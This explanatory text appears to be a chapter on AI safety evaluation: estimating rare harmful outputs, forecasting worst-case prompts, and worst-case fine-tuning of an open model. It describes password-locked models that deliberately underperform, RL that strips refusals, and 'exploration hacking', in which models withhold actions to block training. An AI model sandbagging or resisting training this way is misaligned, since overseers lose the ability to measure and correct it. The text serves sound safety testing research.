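Sampling 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, which draws from a version of the model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. They create the unsafe version by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it writes. The vector is the average difference between activations on unsafe and safe examples. If $q$ is the unsafe version, $k$ the number of responses sampled from it and $h$ equals 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate for prompt $c$ is

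$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i; c)$$

Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version once in ten, and both produce the various harmful responses in the same proportions. Each harmful response from the unsafe version then counts as 0.001. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version would be harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model would be 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

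This method changes how the model computes its responses, but the correction makes the estimate apply to the unmodified model. The unsafe version must stay fairly similar to the original, or a few samples with very large weights will dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two versions' token probabilities, or have the unsafe version write only the opening of a response and the original model write the rest. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

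The method works poorly for any harmful response that the unsafe version seldom writes. Most individual estimates would then be too low, even though the formula is correct on average. Angell and colleagues also compared their results with only 10,000 direct samples per prompt and left out prompts where those samples contained no harmful response. Their estimates far below 1 in 10,000, some as low as 5 in a trillion, therefore have no direct check.

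The rate of harmful responses also changes sharply with the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, none meant to defeat the safety training. For one request, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated rate from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be very different from the rate users will encounter.

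Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways to estimate how often random inputs make a small model produce a given token. The models always chose the most likely next token. One method searches for inputs that produce the given token and corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates it. Both beat plain sampling, and searching over inputs did best.

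*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated Wu and Hilton's comparison for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The input searches often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero, while the earlier extrapolation method tended to overestimate the probability. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which testers wouldn't have in practice. This may explain why the input searches looked better in their comparison.

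Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of typical internal activations, keeps those that pass a threshold for how close they come to producing the chosen token, varies them, and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that pass each threshold, so eight stages that each keep a tenth give one in 100 million. This takes fewer samples than looking for the event directly, for the same reason that a long chain of skills is easier to learn in stages.

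The new method had less overall bias than the earlier extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low. Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the method that tended to overestimate performed better.

Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest events. They came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times. The models had at most four layers and the events were single tokens, so these results don't yet provide a usable estimate of how likely a large model is to take a long harmful action.

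### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues estimate how large the highest risk will be among many more prompts than they tested. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one sampled response shows the behaviour. They convert it to a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds, the line means that each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor.

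For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The negative log of this probability threshold, $-\ln Q$, then falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or two thirds of its earlier value. If it falls to two thirds again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it reaches 4.1 at 100,000 prompts, so the forecast for the worst of them is about 1.7%. This forecast can be made even if none of the 1,000 test prompts produced a visible failure.

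The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measurements. If the one-in-1,000 value were 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast would fall to about 0.6%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability of one specific harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten had an average error of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

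In a smaller test, they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. Testing whole responses is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it requires many samples per prompt. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance-sampling estimates, which require less compute, as inputs to such forecasts.

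Both groups assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or users find new applications for it. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, so their data don't directly support extrapolating from a few thousand tests to billions of uses.

### Recovering capabilities that someone has hidden

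Searching over prompts may fail to reveal an ability even when the model has it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance by training the models further without the password. Because they had hidden the ability themselves, they knew how much performance there was to recover.

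Supervised training on a single correct solution often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code and solving mathematical problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in others. One worked solution can't teach a model to program or solve competition problems in general, so a recovery this fast is strong evidence that the model already had the ability.

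When the demonstrations came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models outperformed that model but remained well below their own performance with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality didn't close the gap. Testers who can provide only mediocre demonstrations may therefore underestimate a hidden ability.

RL needs no demonstrations, but its results depended on how often the locked model succeeded by chance. It restored most of the performance in programming and explaining errors in code. It did worse in mathematics, where the model that the locked model imitated almost never produced a correct solution, and it recovered nothing when the locked model wrote random tokens. Training on mediocre demonstrations before RL often led to high performance in fewer steps than RL alone.

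Hidden abilities could be harder to recover in real models than in these experiments. Most of the experimental models had learned to hide the ability in a short final stage of training. In a small experiment with simple functions, models that had learned to hide it from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models also attempted each task, however badly, which gave RL occasional successes that another model might not provide.

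### Training a model for the worst case

When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can train the model on whatever they like, so testing only the released version misses part of the risk. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure this risk for its open model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

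They first used RL to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology, using web browsing and specialist questions, and for cybersecurity, using 264 practice hacking challenges.

The biology version improved substantially on several tests, mostly because it no longer refused and could use the browser well. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the biology version scored above the expert baseline. The biology version remained below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though its training had targeted that skill. It scored slightly higher than other open models on some tests, and lower than OpenAI's o3 on nearly all of the company's own tests.

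Cybersecurity training improved results on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model hadn't refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too early. gpt-oss had already had extensive training in such skills, which left less for a short additional run to improve.

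Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised training on successful solutions from a stronger model, and had the model choose the best of several possible next actions. Neither method improved results by more than four percentage points. Extrapolating from repeated attempts, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so against a live system would probably expose the attacker.

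These results are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that RL may not restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also did not give the competing open models the same training, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do with those models.

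### What a flat reward curve means

When RL fails to bring out a capability, the average reward stays flat throughout the run. The model may lack the ability, or it may succeed too rarely for training to amplify, as in the key-and-hammer runs that had too few successful groups to learn from. The reward may also be poor, for example because a checker rejects correct answers in an unexpected format.

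Testers can distinguish these causes by running the same few checks and comparing the results with what each cause predicts.

| Check | Ability missing | Successes too rare | Poor reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score known good and bad solutions | good ones score higher | good ones score higher | scores don't separate them |
| Train on a few demonstrations | little change on new problems | clear gain on new problems | gain visible to people but not in the reward |
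| Train on easier tasks | little or no transfer to the hard task | successes spread to the hard task | curve may stay flat here too |
| Run for longer | stays flat | may rise suddenly | stays flat, or rises without real improvement |

Testers should check the reward first because this needs no training. They should also read some rollouts, since a model may be doing the task in a form the checker can't detect.

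The number of demonstrations matters when interpreting the second check. If ten examples raise success on thousands of different problems, the model almost certainly had most of the ability already. If it takes 100,000 examples, they may have taught the ability, and the result is better evidence of what an attacker could train than of the model's hidden abilities. A failure with demonstrations isn't conclusive, because their quality may be low or their style hard for the model to imitate.

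Easier tasks help only if they exercise part of the same skill, as in the Manufactoria experiments. A larger budget can show that an earlier run was too short, as it did for the hammer, but no finite budget can prove that an ability is missing. Testers can at least report how many rollouts they ran and the highest success rate consistent with the results.

The checks suggest that gpt-oss was limited more by missing skill than by poor exploration. The model could already solve the easiest hacking challenges, so RL had successes to reinforce, and demonstrations from a stronger model didn't help much. However, there were only 264 training challenges, and a broader set might have given a different result.

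A flat curve can also occur because the model avoids certain actions during training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned to do this can keep RL from recovering a capability, although supervised training on harmless examples quickly restored it. Demonstrations are therefore the most useful check when testers suspect that a model is holding back, but they are hardest to obtain for abilities beyond those of the people and models available to provide them.
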